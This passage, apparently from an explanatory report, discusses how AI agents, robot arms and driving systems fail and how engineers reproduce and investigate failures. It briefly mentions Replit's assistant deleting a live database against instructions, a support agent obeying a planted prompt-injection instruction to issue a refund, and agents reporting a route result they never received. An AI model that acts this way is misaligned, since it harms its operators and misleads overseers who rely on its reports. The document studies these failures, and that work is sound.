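After each task the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. An agent is well *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on about 80 per cent of the tasks it rates at 80. Calibration has improved in recent models, especially Anthropic's, but every model was still overconfident on τ-bench.

An agent can be well calibrated overall and still give no warning about which tasks it got wrong. If it succeeds on 70 per cent of tasks and reports 70 per cent confidence every time, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which results to check. The researchers also calculated how often a randomly chosen success had received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. On GAIA this ranged from 0.57 to 0.80, where guessing gives 0.5, and the most accurate agent had the lowest score. A company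 that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would miss many of that agent's mistakes.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two sets of tasks are a narrow sample and that they ran each with only one *scaffold*, the program that connects a model to its tools. A different scaffold could change the results considerably. They add that testing at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in actual use, where developers often choose a higher temperature to get better answers.

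### Systematic and random errors

Outcome consistency treats steady success and steady failure alike. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked only at the errors and asked how much of them was random. They used a standard result from statistics:

error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* measures how far a model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and *variance* measures how much individual attempts scatter around that average. The researchers define *error-incoherence* as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its average behaviour is right and all of its error comes from variance.

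For example, suppose a model's code passes a single software test with probability *p*, and a pass scores 1 and a failure 0. The average squared error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Error-incoherence, the share of the error due to variance, is therefore *p*. Nine-tenths of the error is random if the code passes nine times in ten, and none is if it always fails.

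Hägele and colleagues applied this to multiple-choice science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. In every setting, errors were more random when models had reasoned for longer or taken more actions. Harder questions need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, dividing them at the median length. Errors were much more random in the longer attempts, although these succeeded about as often as the shorter ones.

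When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and errors became slightly less random for every model except Sonnet 4, so it does not follow that an operator should make a model think less. An unusually long attempt may be a sign that the model's reasoning has gone wrong, in which case the length would be a useful warning but not the cause of the error. The researchers did not investigate the mechanism.

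Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions and, if anything, more random on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

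Hägele and colleagues predict from these results that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. There are reasons to be cautious about this prediction. In the software-test example, a model that improves from 50 to 90 per cent makes far fewer errors, yet its error-incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, so a higher figure need not mean more erratic behaviour. The measure can also miss a purpose, since a model that wanted to mislead its users and chose a different wrong answer each time would look incoherent. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could dominate if developers train a model towards the wrong objective, though they believe this did not happen to a meaningful extent in their tasks. The commercial models also date from 2025 and are several generations old.

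Separating random errors from systematic ones is still useful after a failure, because they need different remedies. Averaging the answers from several runs reduced o4-mini's variance in proportion to the number of runs but did not change its bias. To use this method, a robot would need enough time to average several plans before it moves.

### Robot arms that move without an instruction

Repeated runs of physical devices are slow and can break things, so researchers do many of them in simulation. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested what six *vision-language-action* models do when there is no task. These models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm, and developers normally score them by how often they complete the task they were given.

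The experiment used a simulated kitchen in which a robot arm could do ten things, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on a plate. Each condition had 200 episodes with the same 200 starting layouts and the same random seeds, and only the text changed between conditions. An arm counted as staying still if it touched nothing, completed nothing and moved less than 5 centimetres.

With an empty instruction, each of the six models moved in all 200 of its episodes. Five of them completed one of the kitchen's tasks in 30.5 to 94 per cent of episodes. The sixth, SmolVLA, rarely completed a task, but in 198 episodes the first object it touched was the stove. The text "xxx" did not stop the arms either. When given impossible requests, such as eating the cream cheese, two versions of Nvidia's GR00T model completed some unrelated task 61 and 73 per cent of the time.

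The likely cause is the training data. Every example pairs an instruction with a person's demonstration of the task, and some developers delete the moments when the arm is at rest, so the models are never trained on a case where the right response is to do nothing.

The movement was entirely systematic, but its result was partly random. Changing the random seed left the overall rates about the same but often changed the outcome from a single starting layout. An investigator who replayed one unwanted episode with a new seed might therefore see the arm do something else, or fail to finish anything, and wrongly conclude that the fault was gone.

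#### Three attempts to keep the arm still

The simplest remedy was to put the sentence "if no task is given do not move" in front of the instruction. It didn't stop any of the six models in any episode. In three of them it increased the number of unwanted tasks, and SmolVLA's success on genuine instructions fell from 75.5 to 1 per cent. The models seem to have processed the sentence as more text for choosing a task.

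A guard on the model's output worked much better. Before the arm moves, the guard has the model generate two sets of planned movements, one for the actual instruction and one for an empty one. If the two differ by no more than the model's random variation, the instruction has made no difference and the guard holds the arm still. In five models, it stopped at least 96 per cent of episodes with an empty or meaningless instruction and wrongly blocked at most 5 per cent of those with a genuine instruction. It failed on the sixth, π0.5, where it let through 34 per cent of the "xxx" episodes and blocked 22 per cent of those with a genuine instruction. The guard therefore needs testing on each model. It also runs only at the start and does not check what the arm does afterwards.

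Jang and colleagues also retrained a GR00T model with some examples in which the correct response was to hold still. They did this three times, changing only the random seed. All three versions stopped completing unwanted tasks when the instruction was empty or meaningless. But one version kept the arm in place in 87.5 to 100 per cent of episodes and another in 1 to 57 per cent, because small movements added up to a slow drift. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the kitchen, all three moved every time. A manufacturer that repeats its training can therefore get a different result from the same remedy, so it has to test the model it will ship.

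In Jang and colleagues' tests, all run in one simulated kitchen, the two GR00T models nearly always followed the text when it asked for a different task from the usual one. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports the opposite from simulations and real robots. When told to pick up a different visible object, the models mostly went for the original one. The researchers could recover the new target from the network's internal signals, so the network had encoded the instruction, but the instruction rarely controlled the action. A probable explanation for the difference is that Jang's kitchen offered ten tasks in the same layout, so during training only the text could identify the right one. Where each layout has its own task, a model can learn to ignore the text and still score well.

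### Cars and driving simulators

In earlier track tests, reported in *Safety Implications of Variability in Autonomous Driving Assist Alerting*, Cummings and Bauchwitz (2022) repeated the same manoeuvres in three Tesla Model 3 cars. They found large differences between the supposedly identical cars and significant variation between runs of the same car. If one car is always late to warn its driver, a mechanic can look for a badly aimed camera or a different software version, but if the same car warns promptly on one run and late on the next, the cause must be something that changes between runs. The cars sometimes did best in a construction zone, the hardest scenario, and worse at apparently simpler tasks such as detecting that they were leaving the road. The results describe driver-assistance software from several years ago, which relied on a person to supervise it.

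Simulators allow far more repeats, but they can be unstable too. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, reran identical driving tests in two open-source simulators. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it passes on one run and fails on another even though nothing has changed. Flaky tests were common, and they affected the results of automated searches for dangerous scenarios. A single simulated pass is therefore weak evidence that a car has handled a situation, and a single failure may come from the simulator.

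Software agents pose the same problem for testers. Huo and colleagues suggest borrowing methods that check a rule across all runs instead of expecting one exact output. For example, the delivery robot may take a different path to the crossing each time, but it must never enter the road on red. Such a test allows harmless variation and catches the unwanted action if it happens during the test.

### Rare events and conditions nobody varied

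A failure that occurs once in a hundred attempts has only a 5 per cent chance of appearing in five runs. The chance rises to 26 per cent with 30 runs and 87 per cent with 200. If the failure occurs once in ten thousand attempts, there is a 98 per cent chance that it will not appear in 200 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent, which may not be true of repeats made on one server in one afternoon. Estimating failure rates far below what testers can observe requires much more exposure and further assumptions.

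Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measurements could have given early warning of several public failures, including one in which Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database against instructions. That is plausible if the assistant broke such rules fairly often, but if it did so once in several thousand sessions, five runs per task would almost certainly have missed it. The paper's appendix matches each incident to a suitable measurement but reports no tests of the products involved.

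Repeating a test does not reveal failures that occur only under conditions nobody thought to include. Three of Jang and colleagues' six models succeeded on at least 95 per cent of ordinary instructions, but repeating those trials would never have shown that the arms also move without an instruction. The researchers found this by trying an empty instruction. Huo and colleagues point out that there is no accepted standard for deciding when an agent has been tested enough, so developers rely on their own judgement about which conditions to include.

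Testers also cannot try every combination of conditions. If the robot's engineers listed ten conditions with three settings each, such as low, medium and high sun, there would be 59,049 combinations, and running each five times would take about 295,000 trials. Fewer than twenty well-chosen tests could cover every pair of settings, including low sun with a parked bus if both were listed, but these tests could still miss a failure that required three conditions at once.

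## Reconstructing a single failure from records and simulation

After a real failure, engineers know at least one dangerous combination of conditions. If the device recorded enough about those conditions, they can study them in detail.

For the delivery robot, the work might go as follows. The operator takes the robot out of service and copies its memory before new data overwrites the old. Engineers rebuild the crossing in a simulator, with the bus and the sun in their recorded positions. They feed the recorded inputs to the robot's software and see whether the simulated robot enters the road again. If it does, they change one thing at a time, such as the position of the bus, until the robot waits. They infer a cause from the results, repair the software, and rerun the scene along with many variations of it.

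*Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) recommends a broader method, why-because analysis, for accidents that also involve people and organisations. Investigators list what happened and what should have happened but did not. For each proposed causal link, they ask whether the later event would have occurred without the earlier one. Engineers can answer some of these questions by experimenting in a simulator.

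### What the record has to contain

Each step needs different data, and a gap at one step limits all the later ones.

| Step | What engineers need | What they often lack |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the record | A complete, time-stamped log | The minutes before the failure, if new data has overwritten them |
| Rebuild the scene | Raw sensor data, the device's position, the weather, other road users | Images at the full rate, data from nearby vehicles |
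| Replay the run | Software and model versions, settings, random seeds, internal state, message order | Seeds and any state held on a server |
| Change one thing at a time | A list of conditions that could have mattered | Conditions that nobody thought to record |
| Name a cause | The system's decisions, operators' messages, witness accounts | The reason for a decision made inside a neural network |
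| Test a repair | The original input, with the old and new software | The old model, if its supplier has withdrawn it |

For software agents, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends a separate log for each component. The model's log would hold its prompts, outside information such as web pages, written reasoning, planned actions and final outputs. Other logs would cover the filters and ordinary programs around the model. Such records are expensive to store and may contain users' personal data, so the paper suggests redacted incident reports, with fuller logs available to investigators who need them.

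Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log, especially when several companies may be liable. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, propose that every component sign its messages and that a recorder seal them at intervals, so that anyone can detect a forged or missing entry. This scheme protects only what passes through the recorded channel, so an instruction that a worker shouts across a warehouse leaves no entry.

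### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* that every robot carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously store its sensor data and internal status. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) turned this proposal into a draft standard for robots that deal directly with people in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*. They call the recorder ethical because they think it irresponsible to deploy such a robot without one.

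Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. The recorder can store sensor readings, the commanded and actual positions of motors, camera images, users' commands and a code for each decision, with a reason if the software supplies one. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

The draft would not by itself give engineers enough to replay the delivery robot's failure. Apart from times and bookkeeping entries, every field in the operating records is optional, including images and decisions. There is no dedicated field for a random seed or a neural network's version, though manufacturers can add their own fields. The suggested default is to save motor and short-range sensor readings every two seconds and camera images every ten. A robot at walking pace covers about 14 metres in ten seconds. If its software examines ten images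 a second, the recorder keeps only one in a hundred, so the image the software misread would probably be lost. A manufacturer could set much higher rates, but the same storage would then hold a shorter history.

Even a slow recorder can settle some questions about an accident, as a rehearsal at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory showed in February 2024. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) had volunteers act out two warehouse accidents involving a powered suit that helps its wearer lift boxes. A recorder stored the suit's readings once a second. Two volunteer investigators who had not seen the accidents then interviewed the participants and examined the log.

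In the first accident, a worker fell during a scuffle and accused the suit's wearer of pushing him. The log showed no arm movement, which suggested that the wearer had not pushed him. But a minor fault that day had stopped the recorder from capturing data from the muscle-activity sensors, so the investigators had low confidence in this finding. In the second accident, a box fell on the wearer, who remembered that the suit had stopped responding. His manager thought he had been too upset to control it properly. The log showed every reading dropping to zero at that moment, and the investigators concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. The organisers had planned the power cut, so this conclusion was correct. However, a sudden loss of all power is about the easiest failure to find in a log, and a misread traffic light would be much harder to detect.

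### Two kinds of explanation for a crash

Even with a good record and a working simulator, engineers need a definition of a cause. The everyday test is whether the event would have happened without the suspected cause. This test fails when there are two independent causes and each is enough on its own. If two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest and either match would have started the fire, removing one match would not have prevented it, so by this test neither match was a cause.

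Philosophers and computer scientists developed the theory of *actual causality* to explain what caused a particular past event, whereas most statistical work on causes concerns what tends to happen. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles.

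After a crash, their method gives each obstacle a variable, set to 1 if the obstacle is present and 0 if it is absent. Each combination of values defines a new scene, and the simulator runs the car again in that scene. The outcome *O* is 1 if the car hits the same obstacle as before and 0 otherwise. An explanation may include only obstacles that the car had observed, because an unobserved obstacle further down the track cannot have influenced the car.

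A *sufficient explanation* is a set of obstacles that gives *O* = 1 when they are the only ones on the track, provided that no smaller part of the set does so. Engineers can use it to reproduce the crash. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) added the *necessary explanation*, a set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene gives *O* = 0, provided that removing a smaller part would not do so. Engineers can use it to work out how to avoid the crash.

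In their example, the car hits obstacle 6.

| Obstacles on the track | Same crash? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation for the crash, and so are obstacles 1, 5 and 6. An engineer who found only the first group might wrongly expect that removing obstacle 3 would prevent the crash. Removing 1 and 3 together breaks up both groups and does prevent it. Obstacles 1 and 3 are therefore a necessary explanation, although they cannot cause the crash on their own. Removing obstacle 6 would also work, trivially, because it is the one the car hits.

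The delivery robot's engineers could make the same mistake. Suppose low sun and the parked bus are enough to make the robot cross on red. The engineers can then reproduce the failure reliably, and the city might ban parking at the crossing. But if an overhanging branch hides the second signal, as the bus did, the robot will still cross on red when the sun is low. To prevent the failure by changing the street, the city would have to deal with both obstructions.

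These definitions are narrower than the ordinary meanings of "sufficient" and "necessary". A sufficient explanation guarantees the crash only when every other obstacle is absent, because an extra obstacle might divert the car onto a safer path. A necessary explanation guarantees only a different outcome, so a car that misses obstacle 6 and hits obstacle 4 has avoided the failure under this definition. Both explanations cover only the scene and not the neural network. An operator who learns that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered can restrict where the car drives, but still has to find out what is wrong with the steering.

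### How the search works and what it costs

Each obstacle can be kept or removed, so 15 obstacles give 32,768 possible scenes and 19 give 524,288. A plain search for a necessary explanation removes single obstacles, then pairs, then groups of three, and so on until the outcome changes. Yaacov and colleagues try to shorten the search by first estimating how much each obstacle affects the outcome.

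Their program removes 50 random groups of obstacles, one group at a time, and notes which removals change the outcome. From these it estimates each obstacle's *degree of responsibility*, defined as 1/*n*, where *n* is the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. Obstacles 1 and 3 in the example each score one half. The program then removes obstacles from the original scene in order of their scores until the crash changes. Finally, it searches the removed obstacles for the smallest group that would have been enough to change the crash.

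Yaacov and colleagues tested this in two driving simulators, with 15 to 19 obstacles in each scene, and did not let the program remove the obstacle the car had hit. On every type of track, the program needed fewer runs than the plain search. On a short, narrow, winding track with 15 obstacles, the number of runs fell from 442 to 161. The reduction was smaller in MetaDrive, the more realistic simulator, where the number fell only from 340 to 324 on a curved road with 19 obstacles.

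They also used the explanations to search for a similar scene in which the car would avoid the original crash, moving only the obstacles named in an explanation. With 400 runs per crash, this always succeeded in the simpler simulator, but so did moving obstacles at random. In MetaDrive, it usually succeeded, and did so more often than random changes or an earlier method, DeCaF. The scenes it found were also usually closer to the original, which makes it easier to see what mattered. A search usually took 7 to 20 minutes, or at most a few seconds per run. In a detailed simulator that needed a minute per run, 400 runs would take almost seven hours.

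Making the estimate requires extra runs, so it does not always reduce the total. In the earlier study of sufficient explanations, which covered 32 crashes, Elimelech and colleagues found that 200 preliminary runs reduced the median total from 1,152 to 399 for scenes with 15 obstacles. For scenes with six obstacles, the search needed only 64 runs without the estimate and 237 with it.

### What the method takes for granted

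Both studies start from crashes that happened in the simulator, so the simulator is already known to produce them. Engineers investigating a crash on a street have to build the scene from records, and their simulation may not reproduce the crash, perhaps because the simulated camera image is too clean or the bus is half a metre out of place. Identical runs can also end differently, as they often did in the tests of two open-source driving simulators described earlier.

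The method also requires a known starting state. In these experiments, that state consists of the car's position, heading, steering angle and speed, which the simulator provides exactly. For a deployed robot, it would also include everything stored in memory, such as a position estimate that had been drifting for an hour. Starting from a freshly reset state can remove the condition that triggered the failure, as the Patriot battery's clock error showed.

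Engineers must also decide which conditions the program may vary. Elimelech and colleagues treat the shape of the track as fixed, so every explanation depends on it without mentioning it. If the delivery robot's engineers let the program vary the vehicles and pedestrians but not the sunlight, they would find that the bus mattered but could not find that the sunlight did. The obstacles in Elimelech and colleagues' work are also independent, so moving one leaves the others where they were, whereas people and cars react to each other. If the bus were removed from the simulation, the cyclist behind it might reach the crossing a few seconds earlier.

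### When the same run does not repeat

The strongest assumption is that the surroundings are the only source of variation, so one run is enough to show whether a scene produces the crash. Suppose the delivery robot also behaves randomly and enters the road in one out of ten runs of the reconstructed scene. If engineers remove the bus and run the scene once, the robot will probably stop, as it probably would have with the bus there. The program could then wrongly mark the bus, or even a litter bin, as necessary for the crash. If removing an object made no difference, the chance of the robot stopping in all of 29 runs would still be about 5 per cent. Replacing each of 161 runs with 29 would take 4,669 runs, and a few harmless objects would probably still look important by chance.

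Engineers can avoid this if they can make the software repeat itself exactly. For systems built on language models, Du and Chen require fixed model weights, deterministic serving and an environment with fixed random seeds, and they process requests one at a time on an otherwise idle server. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot meet these conditions, so its engineers have to repeat each test many times and report how much the probability of failure changed.

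Exact replay is difficult even when no model is running. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, reran an agent's recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the record in printed text, database contents and test results. Four others matched in text and test results but ended with different data in the database, which an engineer who compared only the outputs would have missed. Most of the remaining mismatches were harmless differences in the text of login messages. When the researchers also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 runs matched.

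Two replays of another run matched on every check but behaved differently afterwards. One had received the same token at every login, while the other had received 20 different ones. Liu and Lu logged out of the current session in each replay and then used the first token to change a playlist. The replay with 20 tokens accepted the change, but the other refused it because logging out had cancelled its only token. The list of cancelled tokens was hidden state that was not in the database.

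Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how often failures recur when the model runs live. They collected 536 failures by teams of language-model agents on web tasks, and attempted each task three more times at temperature zero. Restarting from the beginning reproduced the same failure in 68 per cent of attempts. Their tool feeds the agents the recorded replies and tool results up to the step where the failure began, then lets them continue live. This raised the rate to 81 per cent. In most cases the tool could replay only two or three steps, but where it replayed at least nine, its advantage grew to 26 percentage points. The live part still depended on the outside world. In one case, Wikipedia had answered the original request but rejected the repeat.

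#### Which step was to blame

Repeating a run from the middle can also make a harmless step appear to be the cause of a failure, because the agent makes every later decision afresh. Suppose an agent takes three steps, and only the second affects the result, which it ruins 30 per cent of the time. If engineers repeat a failed run from the first step, the agent also repeats the second, so the failure rate falls from 100 to 30 per cent and the first step appears responsible. Repeating from the second step also gives 30 per cent, but repeating from the third, which keeps the faulty second decision, leaves the rate at 100. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) therefore attributes the failure to the last step at which a fresh decision still makes a measurable difference, here the second.

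This rule can mislead when a failure needs two bad decisions. Shah's program then averages each step's effect over many combinations of fixed and repeated steps, which divides the blame between them. In a small artificial example where two steps were equally responsible, it gave them scores of 0.44 and 0.45. The program was checked on artificial models with known answers. The demonstrations used mock tools because an engineer cannot repeatedly issue a real refund as a test.

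#### Whether a repair worked

Unstable runs also make useless repairs look successful. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, an engineer who made a useless change and restarted once would have seen the original failure disappear about a third of the time. The agents also failed at least once in three repeats on 39 of the 54 tasks they had completed successfully.

A correct answer can also hide an unrepaired fault. In one task, the agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They failed because the web pages they extracted did not contain the weather records. When restarted, they still lacked the records but gave the correct figure of 30 per cent from general knowledge, and the automatic marker accepted it.

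A better test runs the repaired code in the recorded situation. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) stores every reply that an agent receives from a model or tool. Engineers then choose which replies to take from the record and which parts to run live with the new code. For six recorded failures, the tests failed with the faulty code and passed both with the repaired code and after harmless changes. The benchmark used simulated model replies. Such a test can show that the new code handles the bad reply that caused the incident, but the model may produce a different bad reply next time.

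### Diagnosis from the recording alone

Engineers often cannot rebuild the scene. Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless haul trucks at customers' sites in Europe. When one stops unexpectedly, the engineers may have only a short ticket from someone in the field and several gigabytes of recorded data. The time on the ticket can be minutes later than the actual stop, and the writer's theory about the cause can be wrong.

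*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) presents a system of language-model agents that works from this material. One agent separates the symptoms on the ticket from the writer's theory. Ordinary programs pick out unusual signals around the time of the failure, and a language model condenses them into a timeline. Four agents then analyse the timeline and the truck's source code independently, each with a different method. A fifth examines the writer's theory, which the other four do not receive. The system merges their explanations and gives a higher rank to those that several agents reached separately.

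Seegers and colleagues tested the system on 12 past incidents with known repairs, which they hid from the agents. The system named the faulty file in one of its top three explanations in 10 cases, and in its first explanation in 8. A single agent with the same model and tools did so in 8 and 6 cases, respectively. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. With only 12 incidents from one company, a difference of two cases could be due to chance.

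Finding the right file is easier than explaining the failure. Two of the company's engineers compared the system's top three explanations with the known repairs. One accepted at least one explanation in 9 cases, the other in only 4. By the stricter engineer's ratings, the system's ranking was no better than a random order. Across incidents, its internal scores barely correlated with the engineers' ratings, so a high score did not mean an explanation was probably right. The timelines were more dependable. Each engineer judged that they narrowed the search in 9 of the 12 cases, and neither found any misleading.

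One incident resembled the delivery robot's. A truck correctly stopped at the edge of a ramp, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported it had noticed the truck briefly exceeding its speed limit and blamed the speed control. All three of the single agent's explanations followed that theory. The actual fault was that the truck checked for dangerous edges only below a certain speed, so briefly speeding had turned the check off. One agent in the team worked this out, but the system ranked its explanation third because no other agent had reached it.

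A recording can support such an explanation, but it cannot show what the truck would have done at a slightly lower speed. The method also looks for unusual signals, so it may miss a fault whose only sign is a message that never arrived. As a next step, Seegers and colleagues suggest turning each explanation into a simulated scene. This would give engineers a short list of conditions to vary, as the obstacle experiments had from the start.

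### What a system's own explanation is worth

If the system contains a language model, engineers can also ask it why it acted, and it will usually give a fluent answer. The model generates this answer afresh from whatever transcript it still has, and it normally has no record of the scores the software used to choose the action. If two actions were almost tied and rounding decided between them, the transcript contains no reason for the choice, but the model can still produce a plausible one. The Claude Code agent that lost its earlier reasoning would have had even less information to draw on.

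Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because it becomes part of the input to the model's later decisions. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that signs of intent and unsafe behaviour often appear in this reasoning before the model acts. That is a good reason to keep and read it, particularly when looking for things to test.

A device's own explanation of a failure may leave out or misstate what determined the action. In one failure that Luan and colleagues studied, a team of agents presented a distance as the result of a route calculation, although it had never received a result. The log of tool results exposed the error, which the agents' text alone would not have revealed. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, the robot models' internal signals contained the new instruction, but the models usually acted on the old one. When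 they did, an explanation that cited the new instruction would have given the wrong reason for the arm's movement, even though the model had registered that instruction.

Language models are also poor at finding causes in other agents' transcripts. Du and Chen cite a benchmark on which the best models identified the responsible agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the decisive step only 14.2 per cent. They also gave models accounts of simulated accidents for which nobody was responsible, with "none" as a possible answer, and the models blamed someone every time. An agent explaining its own failure works from much the same material, so there is little reason to expect it to do far better.

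Engineers can test a stated reason like any other suspected cause. In an example of Shah's, a customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund, and a support agent obeys. Suppose the agent says it issued the refund because the customer had a genuine complaint. Engineers can delete the complaint from the message, keep the planted instruction and repeat the decision many times. If refunds remain just as common, the complaint was not needed. It might still have been enough on its own, just as either obstacle 1 or obstacle 3 was enough once obstacles 5 and 6 were on the track, so the engineers should also repeat the decision with the complaint but without the planted instruction.

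## What accident investigations have and have not established

When a failure injures somebody, investigators can take the equipment apart, question witnesses and read company documents, as well as use logs and simulators. They may learn why nobody caught the fault earlier. How much they learn depends heavily on who holds the evidence. The three cases below all have long public reports.

| Case | Who investigated | What stayed unknown | Statement about recurrence |
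|---|---|---|---|
| Qantas Flight 72, 2008 | A government agency, with the aircraft, its recorders and the failed unit | What made the unit send false readings | The same type of accident will not happen again |
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | A government agency, with full logs from the company | How often the software would have failed with other pedestrians | No rate, but Uber's simulation showed newer software braking in time |
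| Cruise taxi, San Francisco, 2023 | A law firm and an engineering firm, both hired by Cruise | Which video one regulator saw | Once in 10 million to 100 million miles with the old software |

### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The computers contained no machine learning. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), an independent government agency, investigated for three years with help from Airbus and the maker of the faulty part, and published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011).

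The aircraft had three identical data units. Each supplied the flight computers with measurements such as airspeed and *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The computers compared the three angles and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those two differed sharply from the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false reading, or *spike*, but the computers could treat a second spike as valid if it arrived 1.2 seconds after the first. On Flight 72 the first unit sent many spikes without marking them as invalid, and the computers responded as if the nose were dangerously high.

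The accident therefore needed two faults, one in the flight computers and one in the data unit. Investigators explained the first almost completely. Test flights before the A330 entered service had exposed a problem with the original calculation, and Airbus introduced the fault in 1991 and 1992 when it wrote a new version to fix that problem. Engineers tested the new version in the situation that had prompted the change and repeated their older tests, but nobody thought to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

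Investigators could explain the second fault only in part. The unit's processor had sometimes attached the label of one measurement to the value of another, so it could send out an altitude labelled as an angle, but nobody could find out why. Like the Patriot's clock error, the problem disappeared with a restart. Engineers shook the unit, heated and cooled it, and exposed it to strong radio fields, but it never sent the spikes again. In May 2009 investigators flew the same aircraft for almost 11 hours, including about two hours near a naval radio station that many people suspected of causing the fault, and everything worked normally.

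The ATSB judged that a software bug, a hardware fault, heat, vibration and radio interference were unlikely to have triggered the failure. It could not determine whether a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had triggered it by hitting a chip, because it had no practical way to test the units at a suitable facility.

#### The same unit had failed before

On 12 September 2006 the same unit in the same aircraft had sent the same kind of false data. The pilots received a stream of spurious warnings and switched the unit off after about half an hour. Mechanics realigned and tested it, found nothing wrong and left it in service. The ATSB thought this was reasonable at the time because the flight path had not changed, the autopilot had stayed on, and single faults are common on modern aircraft, which carry spare units for that reason.

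A third case followed in December 2008, with a different unit on another Qantas A330. By then Airbus had sent airlines an emergency procedure. The pilots switched off the unit's air data after 28 seconds, and the nose did not pitch down.

More than 8,000 units of this model were in service. If all of them had been equally likely to fail, the chance that at least two of the three cases would involve the same unit was about 1 in 2,700. This supports the investigators' view that the unit had a slight hardware weakness of its own, although no test found one. An operator who relied on the fleet-wide average failure rate would have greatly underestimated the risk from this unit.

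#### Why investigators expected no repeat

Although the trigger was not found, the ATSB wrote that people could be confident "that the same type of accident will not reoccur". That confidence is based on changes Airbus made to the flight computers. Airbus removed the 1.2-second stored value and added further comparisons between the three angles. The computers now reject a unit's air data for the rest of the flight if its readings jump about. The ATSB notice *Angle or attack processing algorithm* describes the aim as a calculation that bad data from any single unit cannot affect.

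A unit may well send false readings again, but if the new calculation works as intended, they should not move the nose, whatever triggers them. In the terms used earlier, the engineers achieved avoidance without reproduction. The maker of the units also changed their self-tests to make such a failure easier to detect, but could do little to prevent it without knowing its cause.

There is reason to be careful with the assurance that the new calculation can cope with any problem in a single unit, because Airbus told investigators that it had assumed the same of the old one. The new assurance does have much better evidence behind it. After the accident, Airbus studied spikes of different sizes, lengths and frequencies, along with other patterns of bad data, and corrected its handling of several other measurements. But the studies covered only patterns that somebody thought of, and the assurance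 does not extend to two units failing together.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and an employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

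Uber gave the investigators comprehensive data and replayed the last seconds of the drive for them. The investigators could compare the car's recorded speed and movements with separate records from systems that Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had built into it. From Uber's data, they worked out how the software had classified Herzberg at each moment and what path it had predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Expected movement |
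|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

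The sensors had therefore detected her in good time, but the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the classification. A person walking at an ordinary pace covers nearly 8 metres in 5.6 seconds, but after each change the software had only a single position, which was not enough to determine that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing away from a marked crossing, and it never classified her as a pedestrian.

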